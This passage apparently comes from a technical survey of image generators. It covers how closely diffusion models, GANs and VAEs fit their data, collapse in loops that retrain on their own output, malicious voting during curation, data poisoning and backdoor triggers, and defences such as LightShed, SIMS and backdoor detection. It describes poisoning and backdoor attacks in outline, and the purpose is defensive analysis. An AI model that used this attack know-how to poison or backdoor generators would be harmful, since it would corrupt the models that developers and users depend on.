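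Here, "ideal" means that the generator can represent any distribution, the training set is unlimited, and training finds the best solution. Wei and Zhang list the last assumption among their limitations, since real training can stop early or get stuck. For a GAN, the discriminator must also stay close to optimal throughout training.

Some conclusions still hold if the generator's output differs slightly from its training data. Suppose the share of any kind of image in the output is within 2 percentage points of its share in the training set. If half the training set is real, a subject that makes up 10 per cent of the real data makes up at least 5 per cent of the training set, whatever the attackers do. It therefore makes up at least 3 per cent of the output. A subject that makes up 1 per cent of the real data could be missing from the output, because it might make up only 0.5 per cent of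 the training set.

The tipping points are more sensitive to imperfect fitting. In the landscape example without real data, malicious users must make 25 per cent of the picks to keep portraits from disappearing and 75 per cent to eliminate landscapes. If each new generator produces a rare kind of image at only 80 per cent of its share in the picks, they need 34 per cent to keep portraits but only 66 per cent to eliminate landscapes. Imperfect fitting can therefore help or hinder an attack, depending on which kind of image is rare.

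### How closely diffusion models fit

The DDPM's training loss is a reweighted version of a likelihood bound. If the fit is exact and the network is flexible enough to make the best prediction at every noise level at once, every choice of positive weights leads to the same solution. With enough small denoising steps, that solution reproduces the training distribution almost exactly.

For an imperfect network, the bound shows how far errors in denoising can affect the finished images. Each finished image is the end of a path that starts from noise. Two sets of paths can't differ less than their end points do, which gives

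KL(q ‖ p) ≤ KL(starting noise) + Σₜ E[KL(true step t ‖ learned step t)]

The first term on the right compares the two distributions at the noisy end and is usually tiny. Each term in the sum is approximately a weight times the network's excess squared error at that step, which is its error beyond that of the best possible prediction. Because every weight is finite, a network that comes close enough to minimizing the DDPM's simpler loss also makes this sum small.

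The weights matter when the network can't be accurate at every noise level. By a calculation from the original DDPM's noise schedule, the likelihood bound gives the least noisy step about 90 times the weight of the middle one. The simpler loss weights them equally, so it trades some accuracy on nearly clean pictures for accuracy on noisier ones. The noisier steps largely decide a picture's subject and layout, while the cleaner ones fill in detail. The simpler loss may therefore suit a theory about the shares of different subjects better than the likelihood bound does.

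In earlier experiments, Dao and colleagues' standard diffusion GAN reproduced the share of digits in its training data almost exactly, but both of Mohus and colleagues' clean models weakened a genuine correlation between two facial features. I think treating a model as fitting its training data exactly is a reasonable approximation for the shares of plainly different subjects, but a poor one for combinations of features.

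### How closely VAEs and GANs fit

A VAE trains on a lower bound, and the size of the gap is known exactly:

log p(x) − bound = KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x))

Here q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for image x, and p(z | x) is the correct distribution given the decoder. If the encoder can match the correct distribution, the gap closes and an ideal VAE reproduces the picked images, as the theory requires. But the usual encoder can output only a simple Gaussian, so training favours decoders for which p(z | x) is close to one, even if another decoder would fit the images better.

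The way people use VAEs can cause a further departure from the theory. A VAE models an image as the decoder's output plus random variation in each pixel, but programs often show only the decoder's output because the added variation looks like noise. Users then pick from smoother images than the model describes. Suppose a one-number "image" has variance 1, and the VAE models 0.1 of that as pixel noise. The displayed outputs have variance 0.9. If the next VAE trains on these and again models 0.1 as noise, its displayed outputs have variance 0.8. After ten rounds there is no variety left, even if nobody attacks the loop.

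GAN training can be unstable and fail to converge, as *Pseudo-Spherical Contrastive Divergence* notes for this type of optimisation. A generator can also score almost perfectly on Jensen–Shannon divergence while omitting a subject entirely. Suppose the subject makes up 1 per cent of the training set and the generator reproduces everything else in the right proportions. The KL divergence from the data to the model is infinite, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.0035, compared with a maximum of about 0.69.

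A GAN's generator also learns only from the discriminator's response to images it has made. If it never makes a castle, it gets no direct training signal for how to make one. In a loop without real data, honest users then have no castles to pick, so they can't bring them back. The theory allows for subjects to disappear over many rounds of picking, but a GAN can lose one in a single round for reasons unrelated to what users want.

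### Settings that trade variety for quality

The theory fails even for a perfectly trained model if the platform doesn't sample from it faithfully. Most image generators have a setting that makes individual pictures look better but the output as a whole less varied. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) treats such settings as biased sampling. GANs can use truncation, which keeps the random input close to the centre of its distribution. Diffusion models use guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the caption or label.

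The bias builds up over repeated training. If each generation of a Gaussian model produces samples with 70 per cent of its true variance, and the next generation fits those samples perfectly, 17 per cent of the original variance is left after five generations.

The platform's setting can also change which users prevail. In the landscape example, with very many options and 40 per cent malicious picks, suppose the setting favours whichever kind is more common, so that a model with 70 per cent landscapes shows users about 73 per cent. (The calculation raises the ratio between the two kinds to the power 1.2.) Without the setting, landscapes settle at 70 per cent from any starting mixture. With it, they rise to 100 per cent if they start above about 4 per cent and disappear if they start below that. A malicious minority can no longer keep portraits from disappearing, because the platform shows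 fewer of them as they become rare. But if an earlier attack had pushed landscapes below 4 per cent, they would disappear even with honest users making 60 per cent of the picks.

This affects diffusion models as much as GANs. To apply the curation theory, a developer needs to check the images users see, including the effect of guidance, rather than rely on a good training loss.

### When a model cannot fit its data

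The choice of divergence matters most when a model is too simple for its data. An example is a single Gaussian with variance 1 that has to fit two groups of data, with 90 per cent centred on 0 and 10 per cent contamination at 10. This is the earlier β-divergence example with the contamination moved from 5 to 10.

Maximum likelihood again puts the mean at the average of all the data, which is now 1. Minimising the Hellinger distance keeps the mean within 0.0001 of 0. The squared Hellinger distance, which can be at most 1, is about 0.05 for a mean of 0 and 0.16 for a mean of 1. Moving the mean towards the contamination worsens the fit to the main group long before it improves the fit to the small one. An ideal GAN with the same restriction would also keep the mean close to 0, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence limits the penalty for ignoring distant data.

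If the model can instead fit two Gaussians in any proportion, it can match the data perfectly. Maximum likelihood, Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon then all give the same fit, with 90 per cent around 0 and 10 per cent around 10. A robust divergence no longer offers any protection because the model can fit both groups rather than only one.

The difference grows when a model is repeatedly retrained on its own output. Suppose each new training set is 90 per cent the model's own output and 10 per cent fresh contamination. After five rounds, maximum likelihood has moved the single Gaussian's mean to 4.1, while Hellinger has hardly moved it. For the flexible model, 41 per cent of the output is now around 10, whichever divergence the developer chose.

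An early test with energy-based models illustrates the same point. *Pseudo-Spherical Contrastive Divergence* (2021) compared likelihood training with losses that weight each example by the model's probability density raised to a power γ. The clean data came from a Gaussian centred on −1 and the contamination from a narrow Gaussian centred on 2. The next table gives the KL divergence between the clean distribution and the trained model, where lower is better. The third column is a calculation for a single Gaussian whose mean and variance are fitted to the contaminated data by maximum likelihood.

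| Contaminated share | Likelihood training | One Gaussian, calculated | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.198 | 0.197 | 0.002 | 0.000002 | 0.0001 |
| 20% | 0.387 | 0.387 | 0.186 | 0.000006 | 0.0002 |
| 30% | 0.544 | 0.544 | 0.543 | 0.312 | 0.0003 |

The new losses worked very well here, though higher contamination required a larger γ. But the second and third columns are almost identical, so the model apparently behaved as a single Gaussian in this test. It could fit only one of the two groups, which is when a robust loss helps.

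A flexible image model has no such restriction. In the paper's image tests, training on contaminated data began only after a warm-up, once the model could already recognise some unusual images, because, according to the paper, a randomly initialised model would learn the contaminated distribution as its target. Likelihood is only part of the reason that models copy bad data, and a GAN's different objective doesn't protect it if the GAN can also fit the bad data.

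Robust diffusion losses fit this pattern too. They can prevent a diffusion model from copying outliers if they change which denoiser is best or make the model learn outliers more slowly. Replacing one divergence with another doesn't prevent copying by itself, because an exact fit minimises both.

### What happens in loops without attackers

Errors accumulate in real models trained in a loop, even without an attacker. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a series of StyleGAN2 models on portraits and a series of DDPMs on handwritten digits, with each new model trained from scratch on the previous one's output. With unbiased sampling, FID rose over the generations in both series, while precision (how realistic the images are) and recall (how much of the real data's variety they cover) fell. The GAN's portraits developed a cross-hatched pattern that grew stronger with each generation, and the DDPM's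 digits were illegible by the tenth.

Truncation and guidance improved precision but made recall fall faster. The digits stayed readable, but the DDPM eventually produced almost the same ten pictures every time. Alemohammad and colleagues report the same trends for Gaussian mixtures, Wasserstein GANs and normalizing flows. According to their summary of work by Shumailov and colleagues, VAEs and Gaussian mixtures also deteriorate when they train only on their own unbiased output.

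Errors accumulated in every model family tested this way. The results can't be used to rank the families, because the GAN and the DDPM were trained on different images.

Limited sampling alone makes even a perfectly suitable model deteriorate, but slowly. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on their own Data* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) proves that a Gaussian model trained repeatedly on its own samples loses all its variance, and that larger samples slow the loss. With 1,000 samples per round in one dimension, the expected standard deviation takes about 2,800 rounds to halve, whereas the GAN's portraits deteriorated visibly within five rounds. A neural network has to estimate far more from its data than a Gaussian model does, and Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that the cross-hatching may come from the network's design. The curation theory leaves out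 such errors, which depend on the model.

### When real data keep a loop stable

Bertrand and colleagues also prove that real data can stop this decline. They consider λ synthetic images for every real one, with no curation, and show that training returns to the best achievable model if

λ · (1 + Lε/α) < ½

Here ε is the optimal-transport distance between the real data and the best achievable model, α measures how sharply the average log-likelihood peaks at the best parameters, and L measures how much that curvature can vary from image to image. Even if the best model is perfect (ε = 0), the condition holds only if synthetic images make up no more than a third of the training set.

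The theorem applies only if training starts close enough to the best parameters and data is unlimited. Meeting the condition is enough for stability, but a loop that doesn't meet it may still be stable. A second theorem allows for limited data and imperfect training, and shows that the model then stays near the best one without necessarily reaching it.

Ferbach and colleagues later relaxed the condition to λ < α/(2Lε), provided Lε is less than α. If Lε is a tenth of α, the original condition allows up to 31 per cent synthetic data and the newer one up to 83 per cent.

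Unlike the curation proofs, these results depend on properties of likelihood that other objectives lack. The average log-probability over a mixed dataset is a weighted sum of the averages over its real and synthetic parts. The model that best fits the real data also best fits the images it generates, so it remains the best fit for any mixture of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't split into such a sum, so if a GAN can't fit the real data exactly, adding its own output to the training data can move it away from its best fit.

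Diffusion models are an intermediate case. The DDPM's average squared error splits into a sum over real and synthetic images, but an imperfect denoiser isn't necessarily the best denoiser for images it generated itself. Strictly speaking, the theorem therefore doesn't cover a DDPM that fits its data imperfectly, even though Bertrand and colleagues count diffusion models as likelihood-based.

They also ran experiments on models that the proof doesn't cover. They tested EDM, a refined diffusion model, on CIFAR-10 and on small portraits, and a flow-matching model on CIFAR-10. Every model deteriorated when trained only on synthetic images. When the training set included all the real images, EDM stayed stable on CIFAR-10 even with an equal number of synthetic ones. On the portraits, it was stable when there was less than one synthetic image for every two real ones. A DDPM also remained stable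 with equal amounts of real and synthetic data, but that test used a two-dimensional toy dataset of eight clusters.

Alemohammad and colleagues were more pessimistic, concluding that keeping the original real images only delays the decline. The disagreement comes partly from differences in set-up. Their StyleGAN2 loop kept adding synthetic images to a growing pool, so the fraction of real data shrank every generation and λ would eventually have exceeded any fixed limit. They also trained each model from scratch, while Bertrand and colleagues continued training the previous model. In another test, Alemohammad and colleagues gave each generation of DDPMs 2,000 new real digits and 2,000 synthetic ones. FID settled at the same level regardless of how many real digits the first model had trained on.

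*Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* (2024) analyzes diffusion models directly. It bounds how far later generations of models can drift from the real data when trained on several mixtures of real and synthetic images, and it accounts for limited data and imperfect training. This is closer to practice than a theory that assumes exact fitting, but the analysis covers only networks with one hidden layer.

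### Malicious curation in other kinds of model

The best evidence that the curation theory extends beyond likelihood comes from an experiment with simulated honest users. Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on a flow-matching model, which is trained to minimize the squared error in its predicted velocities. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 that the simulated users had picked. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that an image showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes. Three independent runs gave similar results.

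In another test, the simulated users preferred images that the classifier recognised with confidence, whatever the class. The average reward rose, but the ten classes became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some than others. Mixing in two real images for every picked one kept the classes roughly equal, and the reward still rose before levelling off. These results agree with the theory.

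These results also have some bearing on malicious users, because the training program receives only the selected images, not users' reasons for picking them. A model that follows honest picks accurately should therefore follow dishonest ones accurately too, as long as both favour kinds of image that the model can learn equally well. This inference is weakest for attacks that promote rare images, which models tend to fit worst.

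Wei and Zhang ran their attack only on DDPMs, and none of the loop experiments described here tested malicious users on a GAN or a VAE. For those models, the theory predicts what an attack would do if fitting were exact, but the ordinary loops show that fitting is inexact. Together, the theory and these loops make such an attack plausible, but they don't indicate how many malicious picks it would need.

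Researchers could narrow this gap without running an attack over many generations. They could train a GAN, a VAE and a diffusion model on the same set of picked images, some common and some rare, and count how often each kind appears in the output. With 10,000 generated images and a reliable classifier, they could measure a share of 5 per cent to within about half a percentage point. If portraits made up 5 per cent of the picked images but 4 per cent of the GAN's output, the GAN would have the 80 per cent reproduction rate assumed earlier, and it would take correspondingly more malicious picks to keep portraits in the output.

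## Which defences work, and against which attacks?

Defences have worked best against attacks that leave a recognisable trace, such as a fixed mark, a familiar kind of pixel change or a planted trigger. Dishonest votes during curation leave no such trace in the images. The only defence Wei and Zhang tested against them was adding real data, which limited the damage but did not give honest users what they wanted.

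### Before training

Developers can check where images come from before training on them. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* recommends limiting the amount of generated material in training sets by using synthetic-image detectors and watermarks, which are hidden signals that generators add to their output. These checks could catch stray output from other companies' models, but not a real photograph with a false caption, which has no watermark. They also wouldn't expose dishonest votes, because honest and malicious users choose among images from the same generator.

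A filter can instead look for unusual images or captions that don't match. Shan and colleagues point out that any filter for Nightshade has to work on millions or billions of samples. At that scale, even a modest rate of false alarms removes many clean images. A rate of 5 per cent, as used in the BadReward tests, would discard 30 million from a collection of 600 million.

Pan and colleagues made existing detectors more accurate by exploiting trigger amplification, the tendency of a poisoned diffusion model to overproduce the attacker's mark. They trained a model on the suspect data and ran the detectors on the images it generated instead of the training images. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC was higher on the generated images in all 54 comparisons,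 which covered three detectors, three datasets, two marks and three poison rates. The average gain, calculated from their results, was 0.06. The largest was on Caltech15 with 1 per cent of images poisoned, where one detector's AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.80.

This method requires training a generator first, and the developer still has to trace the mark back to the poisoned training images. It also depends on a repeated mark, so it would probably miss associative poisoning, which adds none.

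Training an image classifier on the poisoned model's output often made it less vulnerable to the mark. It also helped against WaNet, an attack that slightly warps pictures instead of marking them. With 5 per cent of ImageNette poisoned, WaNet's success rate fell from 99.8 to 3.4 per cent, though on Caltech15 it fell only to 52.4 per cent. This defence leaves the generator poisoned, and the classifiers lost some accuracy on ordinary images. With 1 per cent of the data poisoned by the first of the two marks, accuracy fell from 99.4 to 96.9 per cent on ImageNette and from 99.8 to 90.7 per cent on Caltech15.

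Some filters target the changes that artists make to protect their work. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) report detecting 99.98 per cent of Nightshade images without flagging any clean ones. An attack on a common word might need 20,000 altered images, and at that rate only about four would get through. LightShed also removes the changes, which makes the pictures usable for training again. The University of Cambridge, where Foerster studies, describes the work as a call for better protection.

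LightShed is less reliable against other tools. In a user study in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026), LightShed failed to remove the protection added by Mist, a tool that hinders the copying of an artist's style. Participants preferred the clean images to LightShed's more than 85 per cent of the time. Protection tools also change in response to attacks. *GLEAN* (2024) reported that the makers of Glaze, a similar tool, had released a version that they said better resisted earlier removal methods, and it reported promising results against that version too.

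### During training

Styborski and colleagues compared their defence, which combines JPEG compression, higher noise steps and a mask, with three earlier defences for personalisation: Regen and PDMPure, which use a diffusion model to clean the pictures, and AdvClean. As with LightShed, the "defender" may be someone copying an artist's protected work. The table shows how closely the generated pictures resembled clean pictures of the same object, measured with the image network DINOv2; higher scores are better.

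| Defence | Trained on clean pictures | Trained on altered pictures, average of six kinds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Regen | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| PDMPure | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| AdvClean | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| JPEG compression | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Higher noise steps | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Mask | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| JPEG and mask | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| All three | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Most of the gain came from compression and the mask. Training at the higher noise steps improved results against some changes designed to raise the training loss but worsened them against others, and it added only 0.01 when combined with compression and the mask.

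Against changes that mislead the image encoder, as Nightshade's do, the higher noise steps alone raised similarity only from 0.10 to 0.12. All three measures together raised it to 0.46, so a protection is not durable just because it acts on the encoder. However, these tests taught a model one new object from a few pictures, whereas Nightshade targets large training sets. A mask would also help little when the target is a style that fills the whole picture. The main experiments used existing kinds of alteration, none designed to resist this method.

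Robust losses also act during training, but their tests used random damage or unrelated pictures rather than an attacker who knew about the loss.

### Between rounds of retraining

Two methods are meant to stop a self-consuming loop from deteriorating. Both were designed for loops without an attacker, and neither method's main experiments include malicious curation.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering*, filter the training images before each round. A diffusion network compresses its input into a compact internal code partway through. Cai and colleagues take these codes from the first model, which has trained only on real images, and train a simple classifier to recognise each real image's class from its code. In later rounds, every image in the pool receives a confidence score:

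confidence = exp(o_y) / Σ_c exp(o_c)

Here o_c is the classifier's output for class c, and y is the image's label. The next model trains on the images with the highest scores. The method works because the codes of different classes overlap more with each generation, which makes the classifier less confident about later images.

Cai and colleagues ran five rounds on handwritten digits, portraits and CIFAR-10, training on 1,000 images per round from a growing pool of real and generated ones. On the digits, the filter kept more real images than random selection did. On digits and portraits, it gave a lower FID than the other methods with the same training budget, and similar precision and recall. The filter also needed little computation, since its classifier has about 65,000 parameters, compared with 32 million for the diffusion model in the portrait test.

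The filter would probably do little to stop malicious curation directly. A clear picture of a truck labelled "truck" gets a high score regardless of who picked it or why. In Wei and Zhang's experiments, the images stayed recognisable while the mix of subjects changed, so most would pass. The filter could help indirectly by keeping more real images, but that would also dilute honest users' preferences. The filter might also discard genuine pictures that are hard to classify.

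*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* describes a different method, SIMS, which uses generated images as examples of what to avoid. The developer trains a base model, generates images with it, and trains a copy further on those images. The difference between the two models shows how training on its own output changes the base model. SIMS then moves the base model's predictions in the opposite direction:

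s = (1 + ω) · s_base − ω · s_copy

Here s is the score, the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable, and ω sets the strength of the correction. If the base model gives a value of 10 and the copy gives 11, then with ω = 1 the result is 9.

SIMS improved FID from 1.97 to 1.41 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.39 to 1.04 on small portraits. When the base model's training set included generated images, SIMS prevented any loss of quality in the second generation with up to about 30,000 of them alongside 50,000 real images on CIFAR-10, but only up to about 15,000 alongside 70,000 real images for portraits. Above those amounts, it reduced the loss but did not prevent it. SIMS doubles the computation for generating an image because every denoising step needs both networks.

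The longest test ran for 100 rounds on two-dimensional data, with 1,000 real points and a fresh set of generated points in each round. With 125 generated points per round, ordinary training left the final model 1.7 times as far from the true distribution as the first-generation model, while SIMS at its best setting kept the distance unchanged. With 1,000 generated points per round, the distance grew by a factor of 6.7 under ordinary training and 1.2 under SIMS.

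Cai and colleagues found SIMS unstable over repeated rounds on images, but they used a different version from the one in the original two-dimensional test. They started each correction from the previous round's corrected model, so the corrections compounded. With ω = 1, the weight on the first model after five rounds is 2⁵ = 32 and the weights on the later models add up to −31, so small errors can become large. In the original test, each round trained a new base model and corrected it once, so the weights stayed at 2 and −1.

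SIMS is also unlikely to undo malicious curation. If attackers have filled the training set with trucks, both the base model and its copy produce too many trucks, so the difference between them gives little indication of the problem.

A version of SIMS that used votes could give attackers another way to manipulate the generator. In one test, training the copy on faces that were 70 per cent male raised the share of women in the final output from 50 to about 68 per cent. The paper suggests aligning a generator with users' preferences in the same way, by training the copy on images that users do not prefer. Malicious users could then reject images that others like, and the correction would steer the generator away from those images.

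### Defending the vote

A platform could discard votes that differ sharply from the majority's, but Wei and Zhang warn that this can remove the genuine preferences of minority groups. In the earlier example of landscapes and portraits, suppose 30 per cent of the picks come from people who honestly prefer portraits by three to one. With very many images to choose from and no real data, their picks keep portraits at 10 per cent of the output. If a filter discards those picks, portraits disappear. Picks from malicious users with the same preference would look identical, so the platform can't tell from the votes alone which group it is removing.

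Wei and Zhang also argue that their attack accounts for such filters through its penalty for conspicuous flips. An attacker who expects a strict filter can increase this penalty, but doing so weakens the attack, so a filter might limit the damage even if it detects no attackers. Wei and Zhang leave defences to future work. The later studies that Wei and colleagues summarise cover interacting models and users with varied tastes, but not defences against organised malicious voting.

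Limiting each account's influence would make an attack harder, and nobody would have to judge users' taste. Suppose 10,000 honest users make 10 picks each and 100 malicious accounts make 1,000 each. The malicious accounts then make 50 per cent of all picks. With a limit of 10 picks per account, their share falls to 1 per cent, and the attacker would need about 3,300 accounts to reach 25 per cent. The limit works only if new accounts are hard to create. It also gives less protection where honest users have almost no preference, since in one earlier example 3 per cent of the picks were enough to eliminate a subject.

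A platform could also pay vetted raters to compare a sample of images, then check whether the public's votes agree with theirs. If the raters make 400 comparisons between two subjects and the true preference for one is 75 per cent, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so a shift of 10 points would be easy to see. Ten subjects form 45 pairs, which would require 18,000 comparisons. The cost grows quickly with more subjects, and a small sample would probably miss an attack on one rare phrase. The raters must also share the users' tastes, or a real difference in taste will look like an attack. Wei and Zhang did not test account limits or trusted comparisons.

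### After training

Someone who downloads a finished model can't inspect its training data, but may be able to find and remove a backdoor. According to *BadBlocks* (2025), Elijah was the first defence designed for backdoors in diffusion models, and it can mitigate BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. As Aiken and colleagues describe it, Elijah first searches for a change to the starting noise that pulls generation towards a particular picture. It then generates several images with this candidate trigger and checks whether they are suspiciously alike. Finally, it trains the model further to suppress the trigger's effect while preserving the model's ordinary output.

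TERD also reconstructs the trigger, while Diff-Cleanse removes the parts of the network that seem to carry the backdoor. For text triggers, T2IShield examines how each word of a prompt influences the picture, finds the likely trigger word and edits the model. UFID needs no access to the model's internals. It varies an input slightly and compares the resulting pictures, since near-identical results suggest that a trigger is controlling them. Generating so many pictures takes a lot of computation.

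Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, propose a cheaper test for text-to-image models. It measures how much the noise prediction changes from one denoising step to the next:

change at step t = mean of (n̂ₜ − n̂ₜ₋₁)²

The change stays steady for ordinary prompts but jumps at certain steps when a trigger is present. An auditor can use the company's logs, without the model's weights, to compare each prompt's record with a baseline from 500 clean samples. The company can then repair the model by retraining it only at the suspicious steps. Wang and colleagues report that, across five attacks, detection accuracy was on average 11 per cent better than with earlier methods, and the repair disabled 98.5 per cent of triggered samples with a mild loss of image quality.

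The auditor needs logs that nobody has falsified, and a trigger doesn't show up in them until someone uses it. Repair is also harder when the attacker has changed the meaning of an ordinary word. Wang and colleagues warn that if a model draws a zebra when asked for a dog, deleting that link can also delete what the model has learned about dogs. Nightshade and false captions cause the same problem because they have no separate trigger to remove. The developer has to teach the model the word again, but further training on clean images did little against Nightshade in the Nightshade paper's own tests.

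### Defences and attacks compared

The table includes the defences from earlier sections. "Untested" means not tested in the experiments described here, and "unknown" means that the available evidence doesn't settle the question.

| Defence | Attack or damage | What experiments show | Model family | Did the attacker adapt to the defence? | Cost in clean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running detectors on generated images | False captions with a mark | AUROC rises by 0.06 on average | Diffusion | Untested | Untested |
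| LightShed | Nightshade | Detects 99.98% of altered images | Diffusion | Unknown | No clean images flagged; other costs unknown |
| JPEG, higher noise steps and mask | Six kinds of altered picture in personalisation | Similarity rises from 0.21 to 0.46 | Diffusion | Untested in main experiments | None; similarity rises from 0.46 to 0.48 |
| Robust losses | Random damage, unrelated pictures | Some improvement, but uncertain | Diffusion | Untested | No clear loss in FID |
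| Robust GAN objective | Digits mixed with photographs | FID improves from 37.5 to 29.9 | GAN | Untested | FID changes by about one point at most |
| Robust VAE loss | Poisoned images | Untested for image generation | VAE | Untested | Untested |
| Adding real data | Malicious curation | Subjects return towards their real shares | Diffusion | Untested | Honest preferences have less effect, in theory |
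| Latent-space filtering | Malicious curation | Untested; reduces deterioration without an attacker | Diffusion | Untested | FID improves; precision and recall similar |
| SIMS | Malicious curation | Untested; reduces deterioration without an attacker | Diffusion | Untested | FID improves, but generation takes twice the computation |
| Account limits, trusted comparisons | Malicious curation | Untested by Wei and Zhang | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
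| Elijah | Triggers in the starting noise | Can mitigate three attacks | Diffusion | Unknown | Unknown |
| Step-by-step noise check and repair | Five backdoor attacks | Disables 98.5% of triggered samples | Diffusion | Unknown | Mild loss |
| Search for a suspected target | Triggers in the noise input | Finds the target for three of four GAN attacks | GAN | Untested | None, since the model is unchanged |
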